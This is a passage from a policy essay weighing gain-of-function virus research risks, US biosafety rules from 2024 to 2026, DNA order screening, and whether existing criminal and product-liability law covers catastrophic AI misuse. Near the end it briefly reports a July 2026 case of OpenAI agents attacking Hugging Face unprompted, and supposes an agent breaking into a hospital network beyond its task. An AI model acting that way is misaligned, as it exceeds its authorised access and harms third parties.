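In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated how dangerous this research was. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL). At BSL-2, scientists wear gloves and lab coats and do the riskier steps in a ventilated cabinet. BSL-3 adds controlled airflow and tighter limits on who may enter, and at BSL-4 staff typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply. From accident records, Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that someone in a BSL-3 laboratory would catch what it was studying at about 0.2% a year. For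 a transmissible flu, they took the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic as between 5% and 60%. The yearly chance that one laboratory causes a pandemic then lies between

$$0.002 \times 0.05 = 0.0001 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.002 \times 0.6 = 0.0012,$$

or roughly 0.01% to 0.1%. They expected such a pandemic to kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The result, as *Gain-of-Function Research* reports it, is 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. That range uses the higher probability at both ends. Multiplying the lower probability by the lower death toll gives 200, so the full range is even wider than the published one. Ten laboratories working for ten years would run between a 1% and a 10% chance of causing a pandemic.

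Fouchier replied that these rates did not describe his laboratory. He started from the same accident data and lowered the estimated risk for each of his precautions, such as giving staff filtered-air respirators and vaccinating them against H5N1. He concluded that his research would cause a pandemic about once every 33 billion years. Even if that pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, the expected toll would be about 0.04 deaths a year.

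He was right that an average over many laboratories can overstate the danger of a careful one. But his rate is 3 million to 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and he got it by multiplying several large safety factors together. That is legitimate if the precautions fail independently, but a single mistake can defeat several at once, because people take the strictest precautions only when they know what they are handling. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) admitted that one of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of a milder bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory.

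The accident records can't settle the matter either. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. That is reassuring about the pathogens concerned, but many select agents, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia, hardly spread between people, whereas an enhanced flu would.

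Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that studied the question for the US government, reached an intermediate estimate of a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that accidents in this kind of American research would cause a pandemic. The top of its range for the whole country equals the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for one laboratory. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles Gryphon's figure to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that three-quarters of the research happens abroad, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year for the world. If the pandemic were no worse than Gryphon's estimate for an escaped natural flu, 4 to 80 million deaths, the expected toll would be 640 to 640,000 deaths a year. Even the low end would count as a serious hazard in other industries.

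### What the advocates have said since COVID-19

In May 2021 Sumner wrote on Econlib that doing such work in cities was like letting scientists experiment on hydrogen bombs in the middle of Manhattan. He thought that if the work really were essential, scientists should have done it at remote desert sites and quarantined for weeks before going home. In a comment below the post, he said it seemed obvious to him that "such research should be outlawed", though he added that he might be missing something.

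Sumner made the argument more carefully that summer in *An economist's perspective on 'gain-of-function' virus research*, published in The Hill. Laboratory workers would bear only a tiny part of the harm from an escape, so they have too little reason to prevent one. He asked whether they are a million times more careful with a virus that could kill a million people than with one that might kill a single worker. Competition makes this worse, because laxer laboratories get results sooner. Sumner cited an estimate by Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University, that working at BSL-2 speeds up research ten- to twentyfold. He concluded that the risk to the public was probably unacceptable.

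Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who is more libertarian than most of his party, called gain-of-function research "a death wish for the world" in his Townhall column *Gain of Function Research* (February 2023). He argued that it had lost its purpose because scientists no longer need to guess how viruses might mutate in order to prepare vaccines. With messenger RNA (mRNA) technology, he argued, they can design a vaccine within days of reading a new pathogen's genetic sequence. He did not demand a ban, but wrote that strict oversight would be imperative if the research was to continue "in any form".

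Matt Ridley, a British science writer who co-wrote a 2021 book on the origin of COVID-19, argues in *How Innovation Works* (2020) that innovation flourishes in freedom. In *Virology poses a far greater threat to the world than AI*, published in the Spectator in November 2023, he complained that there was almost no debate about regulating high-risk virology, while politicians panicked about the "fairly remote" risk of AI. He is aware that this may seem at odds with his support for free innovation. Also in the Spectator, he attacked Greenpeace for pressing governments to regulate a genetically modified crop "impossibly" tightly, then said that people like him who wanted more regulation of one small part of virology were rather lonely.

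Ridley's fullest argument is in a December 2025 article, *The peril of playing with viruses*. He writes that a decision to handle a toxic chemical concerns the scientists and their immediate neighbours, whereas a decision to handle an infectious virus concerns everybody, because an escape could reach anyone. He therefore wants the public to have a say in which experiments go ahead. This is close to the libertarian objection to imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. It also goes further than a call for better containment, since it would let voters refuse an experiment that scientists consider safe.

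Alex Tabarrok, a George Mason University economist who calls himself "more regulation-averse than most", published the most detailed proposals in *What Follows from Lab Leak?* (Marginal Revolution, March 2025). He wants a "Biological IAEA" that could inspect high-containment laboratories without warning, as the IAEA inspects nuclear enrichment plants. He would require gain-of-function work on viruses that could cause a pandemic to be reviewed and done at BSL-3 or BSL-4, and he would keep BSL-4 laboratories out of big cities and hurricane zones. He doesn't ask for a ban, and he thinks journals could do much of the enforcement by rejecting papers that don't document their safety practices.

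The position of Tyler Cowen, who writes the Marginal Revolution blog with Tabarrok, is less clear. Sumner cites his view that proof of a laboratory leak would badly damage the Chinese government's prestige, but this political judgement doesn't show whether Cowen would restrict the experiments.

### How much depends on where COVID-19 came from

Nobody has settled whether the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or passed to people from an animal. City Journal's *Unnatural Enhancement*, published by a free-market think tank, treats the answer as decisive, on the grounds that virologists can carry on as before if the virus came from nature. Ridley thinks a leak is almost certain, and much of his anger depends on that. In TheMoneyIllusion's *Case closed?*, Sumner judged that the evidence pointed increasingly to an animal origin. But he had already said that research that could kill 100 million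 people should stop either way, because scientists thought a leak was possible.

Tabarrok takes a position between them, arguing that the origin matters "on the margin". He says people already knew that animals pass viruses to humans, so another example adds little, but proof that a laboratory had killed about 20 million people would raise the total risk. He estimates that 500 to 1,000 laboratories could make such a virus.

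A rough calculation shows how much of the argument depends on a leak. Scientists widely believe that the H1N1 flu of 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because its genes closely matched a strain from about 1950 and it could hardly have gone so long without mutating unless someone had frozen it. Suppose it killed 500,000 people. Averaged over fifty years, that is 10,000 deaths a year. If COVID-19 also came from a laboratory, it adds 20 million deaths, or 400,000 a year. Someone who puts the chance of a leak at $p$ should then expect laboratories to cause about

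$$10{,}000 + 400{,}000\,p$$

deaths a year. At $p = 0.6$ that is 250,000 deaths, and at $p = 0.1$ it is still 50,000. So the origin changes the size of the risk a great deal, but a sceptic would need to be very confident in an animal origin before ignoring it. Two events are a thin basis for any average, of course.

The calculation supports stricter laboratory safety in general more than it supports restrictions on gain-of-function work. Nobody had made the 1977 strain more dangerous, and some scientists suspect that it had been weakened for a vaccine. If a virus did leak in Wuhan, it could have been a wild one collected from bats. A rule against enhancing viruses would not have prevented the 1977 escape or such a leak in Wuhan, whereas Tabarrok's inspections might have. The argument for restricting enhancement itself relies mainly on estimates, like Lipsitch and Inglesby's, of what a new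 and more transmissible virus could do.

### Faster vaccines and stricter laboratories

During the pandemic, Tabarrok campaigned for regulators to take more risks. He wanted them to give as many people as possible a first vaccine dose before anyone got a second, consider smaller doses, allow cheap rapid tests, and permit human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. He also advised the US government on incentives for making vaccines faster, according to his official Mercatus Center biography, *Alex Tabarrok*. Cowen and Patrick Collison objected to slow funding. With the biologist Patrick Hsu, they reviewed Fast Grants, their scheme for funding COVID-19 researchers quickly. Cochrane highlighted their finding that 64% of recipients who answered a survey said the work would not have happened without the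 grant. One grant supported a successful saliva test from Yale, whose School of Public Health had not funded it in time.

A benefit-cost analysis can support both quicker approval for vaccines and slower approval for virus experiments, because caution doesn't always mean doing less. A healthy volunteer in their twenties had very roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from COVID-19, so a challenge trial with 100 volunteers would cause about 0.01 expected deaths. In January 2021 the disease was killing more than 10,000 people a day. If the trial brought a vaccine forward by one day, and that prevented only 1% of one day's deaths, it would save 100 lives. The volunteers would also have agreed to the risk and could stay in isolation if infected.

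The same comparison gives a different answer for the ferret experiments if Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures are right. At their lower figure of 200 expected deaths per laboratory-year, each laboratory would have to save more than 200 lives a year to justify its work. At their higher figure of 1.4 million, it almost certainly couldn't save enough. At Fouchier's figure of 0.04, nearly any benefit would be enough. One cost-benefit rule can therefore lead someone to both of Tabarrok's positions, but only if they believe that accidents are far more likely than Fouchier says or that the research yields very little knowledge.

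Defenders of the research can answer with the best argument for light-touch regulation, that nobody sees the medicine a rule prevented. For example, critics of the latest American restrictions warned in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the rules could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. Sumner and Tabarrok judge the research by its expected harm rather than by Thierer's "highly probable" condition, which a 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic would fail. Sumner also doubts that the people who do the research can judge that harm fairly.

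Paul's point about mRNA makes the two positions support each other. Designing a vaccine now takes days, but testing, approving and manufacturing the COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year. As long as vaccines take that long, knowing in advance which mutations to fear could be valuable. If regulators cut the delay to the 100 days that Tabarrok hopes for, there is less reason to make dangerous viruses to anticipate natural ones. Somebody has to pay for the faster vaccines, however, and in August 2025 the US health department cancelled about $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects while it was also restricting gain-of-function research.

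### American policy from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy, to take effect a year later, on how funding agencies should review research on "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". Inglesby and Lipsitch supported it in a newspaper essay, which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024) summarises. Paul did not support it. He told Reason, in an article that Libertarian Guide's *In Congress, Debate Rages About How To Prevent the Next Lab Leak* reposted in part, that the NIH was like a fox fixing the rules for the hen house. Reason's reporter added that both the 2014 pause and the 2017 review had let the NIH decide which of its own projects needed outside scrutiny.

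Paul proposed the Risky Research Review Act, which would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board in the executive branch, outside the NIH. No agency could fund high-risk research without the board's approval. According to LegisTrack's *Risky Research Review Act*, an unofficial summary, the board's decisions would bind federal agencies but apply only to federal funding. A Senate committee approved a revised version by 8 votes to 1 in 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. Paul reintroduced the bill in March 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025) reports that the committee approved it that July by 11 votes to 2.

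In *A Risky Review of Research*, Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz (2024) called the revised bill "deeply flawed" and had warned that the original would slow the life sciences. Paul's allies usually make that complaint about delay against other regulators. Requiring a board to approve certain projects in advance is the "permission" that Thierer opposes, although here scientists are asking for public money, and the public has to decide somehow which requests to grant.

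On 5 May 2025, a day before the Biden policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern, and in countries without adequate oversight. It suspended domestic funding for such research until officials wrote a new policy, due within 120 days. It also called for a strategy to limit and track such research done without federal funding, including proposals for new laws if existing powers fell short. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* objected that the order's wording was broad enough to stop a high-school biology class.

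The 120-day deadline for the new policy passed on 2 September without one. That month, Britschgi (2025) reported in Reason that biosafety advocates feared the administration was retreating from its promise. Although Reason is a libertarian magazine, he complained that the government was restricting too little. In February, Redfield and Moffit (2026) noted in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that there was still no policy and that Paul's bill was still waiting for a vote in the full Senate. Robert Redfield, who directed the CDC during Trump's first term, and Moffit wanted an independent commission to have the final say on grants.

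Officials released the United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research in the summer of 2026, nearly eleven months after the deadline. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy ends federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research and strengthens oversight of other research that could threaten public health or national security. It also limits U.S. funding for research in countries with weak safety standards. The policy goes further than Paul's bill, which would let a board approve some dangerous projects. But a later president could withdraw the policy, whereas only Congress could repeal the bill if it became law.

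In *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, published a month before the executive order, Mills (2025) partly blamed scientists for what was coming. They had argued over the research among themselves for years, and he concluded that governing it was never a purely technical problem for specialists to solve. Ridley makes the same point more bluntly when he demands that the public have a say.

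### Screening orders of synthetic DNA

Anyone who wants to build a virus from published data needs DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs from companies that make it to order. A company can screen an order by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and checking that the customer is a genuine researcher. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009. Canadian scientists showed that the risk is real when they announced in 2017 that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. Ridley raised the same concern when he complained that terrorists could even learn from a Chinese team's paper where to order the ingredients.

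Screening orders for synthetic DNA has support from officials who dislike most technology regulation. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan, whose introduction David Sacks co-signed, called for the requirement again. It also called for enforcement in place of voluntary promises, and for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, since a buyer turned away by one company can try another. The plan mostly aims to remove obstacles to AI, but screening belongs in it because it works the same way whether a customer took the design from a journal or got help from an AI model.

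An advocate of permissionless innovation who accepts only one biological rule has good reason to choose the screening of DNA orders. Screening barely affects honest scientists, stops no experiments, and applies to a physical product sold by a limited number of firms. A rule that depends on federal funding leaves a gap, however, because terrorists are unlikely to be federally funded. Closing the gap would require a law that binds every supplier and the makers of machines that let laboratories print DNA themselves.

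### Which ground fits

An objection to public funding fits the American measures best, but it is not the advocates' main argument. Paul's bill covers only grants, but he calls the work a death wish for the world, a charge that applies equally to privately funded research. Sumner wanted to outlaw the research, and Tabarrok wants inspectors in every country, so their concerns also go beyond how taxes are spent.

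A weapons purpose doesn't explain the exception either. Ridley quotes Ebright's claim that the only possible products of one set of Chinese experiments are weapons of mass destruction, but the scientists who did them were studying a pig disease. Almost everything in biology is dual use, so Tabarrok suggests turning the Biological Weapons Convention into a "Biological Dangers Convention" that would not depend on intent. The order and the 2026 policy both mention national security, which helps to explain why they are strictest about research abroad. But national security can't explain concern about an accident in Boston or Rotterdam.

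That leaves severity as the reason for an exception, with controllability as a practical limit. Tabarrok uses both when he compares the tens of trillions of dollars in losses from COVID-19 with the cost of better laboratories and adds that targeted reforms are feasible because relatively few laboratories and researchers do the work. His reasoning supports inspecting laboratories and screening DNA, but it is much less useful after a paper like Fouchier's is published, because nobody can monitor everyone who reads it.

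## The argument that existing law already covers catastrophic AI misuse

An AI model can explain a published paper on a dangerous virus, step by step, to someone who couldn't otherwise follow it. Many advocates of light-touch regulation reply that the law already deals with this danger. Mass murder is a crime whether or not the murderer used AI, so they argue that the government can punish the murderer without regulating the model.

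### The argument and its versions

The argument has four steps:

1. Every act that would cause mass casualties, such as spreading a disease or releasing nerve gas, is already a crime.
2. The law binds the person who commits the act, whatever tool that person uses.
3. The threat of punishment, together with police work, is therefore enough to keep the danger down.
4. So the government needs no rule on AI models themselves.

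Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of this argument in a June 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* (Guzman, 2023) described the essay as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen dismissed fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society or take all the jobs, but he agreed that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He wrote that hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and concluded, "We don't even need new laws." He added that legislators can ban any new bad use that somebody thinks of. He also wanted the government to use AI for defence, for example to find security flaws and hunt terrorists.

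Think tanks have been more careful. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* accepts regulation where current law is inadequate and market failures are substantial, if regulators first show that a problem exists. It also grants that existential risks may need "more aggressive solutions" than everyday ones. In the R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (June 2026), Ed Tarnowski makes a related argument about hacking. He thinks it is a mistake to withhold the best AI tools from defenders, because they have always had to fix software flaws before attackers found them. He cites a test by the security company Aisle in which all eight of the cheap, freely available models tested detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate its model Mythos. However, Aisle gave those models the relevant code, and knowing where to look is a large part of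 finding a flaw.

On 14 September 2026, after several AI company heads called for slower development, President Trump wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Acharya and Jackson's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* reported that he appeared to be playing down industry leaders' concerns about misuse. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) said it was unclear which rules he meant.

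David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, relied on civil law instead. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he told OpenAI and Anthropic that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

These versions differ in who would enforce the law and against whom. Andreessen would punish the user. Trump claims that officials can already control the companies, and Sacks expects victims to sue the companies. An objection to one version may therefore not apply to the others.

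### What federal law prohibits

The first premise is largely correct. The United States has many weapons offences, partly because the biological and chemical weapons treaties oblige their members to restrict these weapons at home (Garcia 2004, *Biological and Chemical Weapons*). The table lists the main federal offences and the longest prison term for a first conviction under each. Most of these laws also punish attempts and conspiracies.

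| Offence | Who commits it | State of mind that prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (18 U.S.C. 175) | Anyone who makes, acquires or keeps a germ or toxin as a weapon, or helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so | Knowledge, and a purpose of using it as a weapon | Life |
| Unjustified possession of a germ or toxin (same section) | Anyone who holds a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Knowing possession | 10 years |
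| Chemical weapons (18 U.S.C. 229) | Anyone who makes, acquires or uses one, or helps another person to | Knowledge | Life |
| Atomic weapons (Atomic Energy Act) | Anyone who makes, acquires or possesses one | Knowledge | Life |
| Nuclear materials (18 U.S.C. 831) | Anyone who handles them without authority where death, injury or great damage is likely | Intentional handling | 20 years, or life for some deaths |
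| Teaching weapon-making (18 U.S.C. 842(p)) | Any person or company that teaches it or distributes instructions | Intent that someone use the teaching in a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient means to | 20 years |
| Computer fraud (18 U.S.C. 1030) | Anyone who sends code that damages a computer without authorisation | Knowing transmission and intent to do damage | 10 years, or life for a knowing or reckless killing |
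| Material support (18 U.S.C. 2339A and 2339B) | Anyone who gives terrorists money, training, expert advice or other help | Knowledge or intent that the help will serve a terrorist crime, or knowledge that the recipient is a terrorist organisation | 20 years, or life if someone dies |

The biological weapons section of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to assist "a foreign state or any organization" to get such a weapon, but this doesn't cover helping someone who works alone. Prosecutors would have to charge the helper under the general law on aiding and abetting, which treats anyone who intentionally helps with a federal crime as if they had committed it. The offence of unjustified possession lets police arrest someone for keeping a large quantity of a toxin, even if they can't prove what he planned to do with it.

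### A user who gets help from a model

Suppose a biology graduate with a grudge spends a month asking a chatbot how to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen, and the chatbot helps him. The company that built the chatbot runs it on its own computers, so every message passes through the company's systems.

At first the graduate only asks questions, which is not a crime. To convict him of an attempt, prosecutors must show that he intended to make a weapon and took a substantial step towards one. Ordering a culture and equipment would probably be enough, given evidence of that intent. Once he has the pathogen, he is probably guilty of unjustified possession as well. If he told the chatbot what he was planning, the transcripts would be excellent evidence against him. As the second premise claims, the same law would apply if he had used a library instead.

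The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the ban on teaching weapon-making applies to companies as well as individuals. But a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot doesn't intend anyone to commit a violent crime with it, so prosecutors would have to prove it knew that a particular user intended to. The user may have typed out his whole plan without any employee reading it. Courts generally judge what a company knows by what its employees know, so showing that the model received the plan would probably not be enough.

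The case would be much stronger if the company's safety staff had read the messages and left his account open. This gives companies an incentive not to look at suspicious conversations, because a company that never looks is less likely to know about a crime. Courts treat a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if he knew it, but only if prosecutors show that he already believed it was probably true. Knowing that some user will eventually ask for a weapon isn't enough.

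Prosecutors have used the teaching ban against human instructors. In *United States v. Christopher Arthur*, the appeal judge Agee (2025) considered the part of the offence that depends on what the teacher knows about the pupil. A jury had convicted Arthur of teaching bomb-making to an FBI informant, and Arthur had carried on with the lesson after the informant told him he wanted to attack federal agents. If a company's software did the same, there might be no person at the company who knew of the user's plan.

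Other criminal charges run into the same problem. A guide on the legal site Just Security says that criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. The Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill*, by a professor of criminal law, applies this to developers. If they made a model for lawful purposes and had no stake in the crime, prosecutors can't prove that they had an accomplice's state of mind, however foreseeable an occasional tragedy is. The professor compares them with Lauria, who ran a telephone answering service in California and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. In 1967 a court dismissed the conspiracy charges against him because knowing about their crimes didn't prove that he meant to further them. The court suggested that knowledge alone might be enough if the crime was serious and violent, but Lauria knew who his criminal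 customers were, and an AI company usually doesn't.

Florida may test these limits. Ramsden and Loring (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, reported that the state's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a deadly shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused man allegedly asked ChatGPT about weapons, timing and location. Ramsden and Loring call the investigation one of the first public attempts by an American state to explore an AI developer's criminal liability for a user's violence, and they think state of mind is the central difficulty.

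If the graduate had downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the files for anyone to run, the developer would never have seen his messages. It would be in much the same position as someone who publishes a chemistry textbook. The Congressional Research Service concluded that Congress may punish instruction in violence only when the instructor intends the lessons to be acted on or knows fairly specifically that they will be. Under that rule, the developer of an open-weight model faces almost no risk of criminal liability, so criminal law would have to prevent misuse by deterring the graduate himself.

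### Whether the threat of punishment is enough

Punishment deters people who expect to survive, expect the police to catch them and care about going to prison. This describes bank robbers much better than it describes the people most likely to want a mass-casualty weapon. Murder was already illegal in Japan when members of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that expected the end of the world, killed people with the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995 they released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

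The American biological weapons offence applies to crimes committed abroad by or against Americans, but the authorities still have to identify and arrest the attacker. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect, Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Attackers abroad may be known and still out of reach. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, but he has never stood trial.

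The threatened punishment also stops increasing beyond a certain level of harm. Many of these laws allow at most a life sentence, which an attacker can receive for killing a few people, so the law gives him no further reason to prefer killing ten people to killing a million.

A defender of the argument can reply that punishment is only part of the third premise. Laws on attempt, conspiracy and possession also let police arrest people before they carry out an attack. AI may even help, since someone who plans an attack with a hosted chatbot leaves a record that reading books wouldn't, although this works only if somebody looks at the record and tells the police. A defender can add that terrorists have very rarely killed many people with biological weapons. But that may be more because such weapons are hard to make than because terrorists fear prison, in which case it won't stay true if AI makes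 the weapons easier to make.

Andreessen's suggestion that legislators ban new bad uses as they appear has a precedent, described by the Congressional Research Service. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet. In June the Senate approved a ban on teaching bomb-making, but House and Senate negotiators removed it from three successive bills, partly over free speech concerns. In 1997 the Justice Department reported that existing laws on conspiracy, aiding and abetting, and material support did not give prosecutors a satisfactory basis for some of the cases that worried senators. Congress passed the ban in 1999, more than four years after the bombing.

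The argument from existing law was designed for misuse, where at least one person is guilty, but some harms leave nobody to punish. Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to find some missing data, and the agent breaks into a hospital's network to look for it. The user didn't ask for a break-in and the developer didn't want one. Computer fraud requires intent or knowledge on somebody's part, and a program can't go to prison. In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to.

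### Product liability in place of regulation

Sacks's version avoids several of these problems, because a victim who sues a company over a defective product doesn't have to prove that anyone meant harm. Liability also leaves the choice of safeguards to the company, which knows its product best and must pay for accidents, rather than to a regulator who has to guess in advance which ones will work. Sacks expects market pressure to encourage safety too, since customers don't want models that behave unpredictably.

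*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks told the two companies to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. Sacks offers product liability as an alternative to official approval. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, told Scripps News that before building an AI system a company should have to convince "someone who can say no" that it can control the system. Asked about companies that call their own technology dangerous, Sacks replied, "If you can't control it, then don't do it" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Sacks and Aguirre agree that a company that cannot control its technology should stop, but under Sacks's plan the company itself decides whether it has control,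 and a court may disagree after something goes wrong.

A lawsuit against the company would be hard to win. The biology graduate's victims would have to show that the chatbot was defective, that its help made the difference, and that his decision to commit murder doesn't relieve the company of responsibility. American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as a product. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack had brought under a different law. It held that Twitter, Facebook and Google had not aided the attack merely by running services that ISIS supporters could use like anyone else.

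Even if courts made such cases easy to win, liability would fail for the worst disasters because no company could pay. Take a company worth \$1 trillion and a value of \$10 million for each life. The company could compensate the families of

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}{\$10{,}000{,}000} = 100{,}000$$

victims before it had nothing left. A disaster that killed ten million people would cost it no more than one that killed 100,000.

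This weakens the incentive long before any disaster occurs. Suppose the company's model creates a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people, and a safeguard costing \$2 billion a year would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. The safeguard prevents 9,000 expected deaths a year, worth \$90 billion. But the company can lose at most \$1 trillion, so the safeguard saves it only

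$$0.0009 \times \$1 \text{ trillion} = \$0.9 \text{ billion}$$

a year in expected damages. A company that cared only about lawsuits would not buy it, although it is worth 45 times its cost. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worse for a small developer, which has less to lose. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, but no insurer could cover \$100 trillion either.

Sacks's example, a damaging cyberattack, is much better suited to liability. The costliest attacks so far have caused perhaps \$10 billion in losses, which a large AI company could pay, and a company that knows it will have to pay has good reason to be careful. His argument is therefore sound for some serious harms, but it stops holding at about the level of harm where a catastrophe exception would begin.

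Constantin points out that the European Union has also chosen strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that the maker was careless. From 9 December 2026 its rules treat standalone software as a product. But the EU combines liability with an AI Act, which includes duties that apply to the most capable models before anyone is hurt. Sacks doesn't rely on liability alone either. He supports some transparency and auditing standards, as long as the auditors are independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg interview.

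### Weapons law already works in advance

The most serious objection to the argument is that the American laws it relies on restrict dangerous materials before anyone causes harm. A laboratory must register before it may hold any of the select agents, which include anthrax bacteria. The FBI checks the people who will have access, inspectors visit, and the laboratory needs approval before it sends a sample elsewhere. Under the U.S. Code, a "restricted person", a category that includes convicted felons and fugitives, commits a crime merely by possessing a listed agent. Anyone who transfers one to a person they have reasonable cause to believe is unregistered faces up to five years in prison, whether or not either of them intended harm.

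Nuclear materials are subject to similar control. A private company can't possess enriched uranium or plutonium without a licence, and it must account for and guard the material. The U.S. Code's *Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles* (2022) chapter also makes unlawful dealings in nuclear materials a crime, so people who evade these rules can be punished.

Congress introduced many of the controls on pathogens because criminal penalties had proved inadequate. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Using plague as a weapon was a crime but possessing it was not, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for lying on his order. The next year Congress told health officials to regulate transfers of dangerous agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it made unjustified possession a crime and extended registration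 to every laboratory that held a listed agent.

The first three premises of Andreessen's argument apply to anthrax as well as to AI. Mass poisoning is a crime, the law applies whatever germ the poisoner uses, and the police can look for him. If those premises were enough to show that AI models need no rules, they would also show that laboratories holding anthrax need not register. Few light-touch advocates accept that conclusion about anthrax, and those who reject it need another reason to treat AI models differently.

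Advance rules don't stop everyone. Ivins worked with anthrax legitimately, so registration did not keep him away from it. But this objection is about how effective advance rules are, and an advocate who raised it against AI rules would have to apply it to pathogen rules too.

### Materials and information

The usual reply is that weapons law controls materials, while an AI model is information. Andreessen makes this contrast, writing that AI isn't scarce like plutonium because it consists of "math and code", the easiest material in the world to come by. He thought that stopping its spread would take a world government that monitored every computer. This controllability ground has some support in the history of weapons. In 1997 the Justice Department found that anyone could easily get detailed bomb-making instructions from reference books, underground publishers and the internet. The government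 responded by punishing people who teach bomb-making with criminal intent, without banning the books.

Existing law regulates some information in advance, so the line between materials and information isn't as clean as the reply assumes. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, unless the government releases it. In 1979 officials used this law to get a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but they gave up when similar information appeared elsewhere. According to an article on the national security law site Lawfare, American arms-export rules require government authorisation for almost any sharing of controlled technical data on military biological agents with foreigners. Even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about how a model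 could help to weaponise anthrax may cause difficulty. Such restrictions hinder researchers who test whether AI models are dangerous.

An AI model also isn't always mere information. A published model is a file that anyone can copy, and no law could reliably recall it. A hosted model is closer to a service that a company runs on its own machines. The company can check who its customers are, refuse certain requests and close accounts, much as a DNA supplier can turn away a suspicious order. A government could require those steps without monitoring anyone's home computer. Andreessen's reply is therefore a strong objection to rules meant to contain published models, but a weak one to rules for hosted models. Strict rules on hosted models would still be less useful if a published model were almost as good.

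The reply also changes the argument. Andreessen first claimed that existing law makes new rules unnecessary, but the contrast with plutonium supports the different claim that new rules would not work. Someone could accept the second claim and be much more worried than he is, because existing law can hardly cover a danger that no rule can contain. His proposal to use AI for defence is more helpful, since better vaccines and faster security fixes protect people even from attackers whom nobody can deter. It is also compatible with regulating hosted models.

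### How much AI models help

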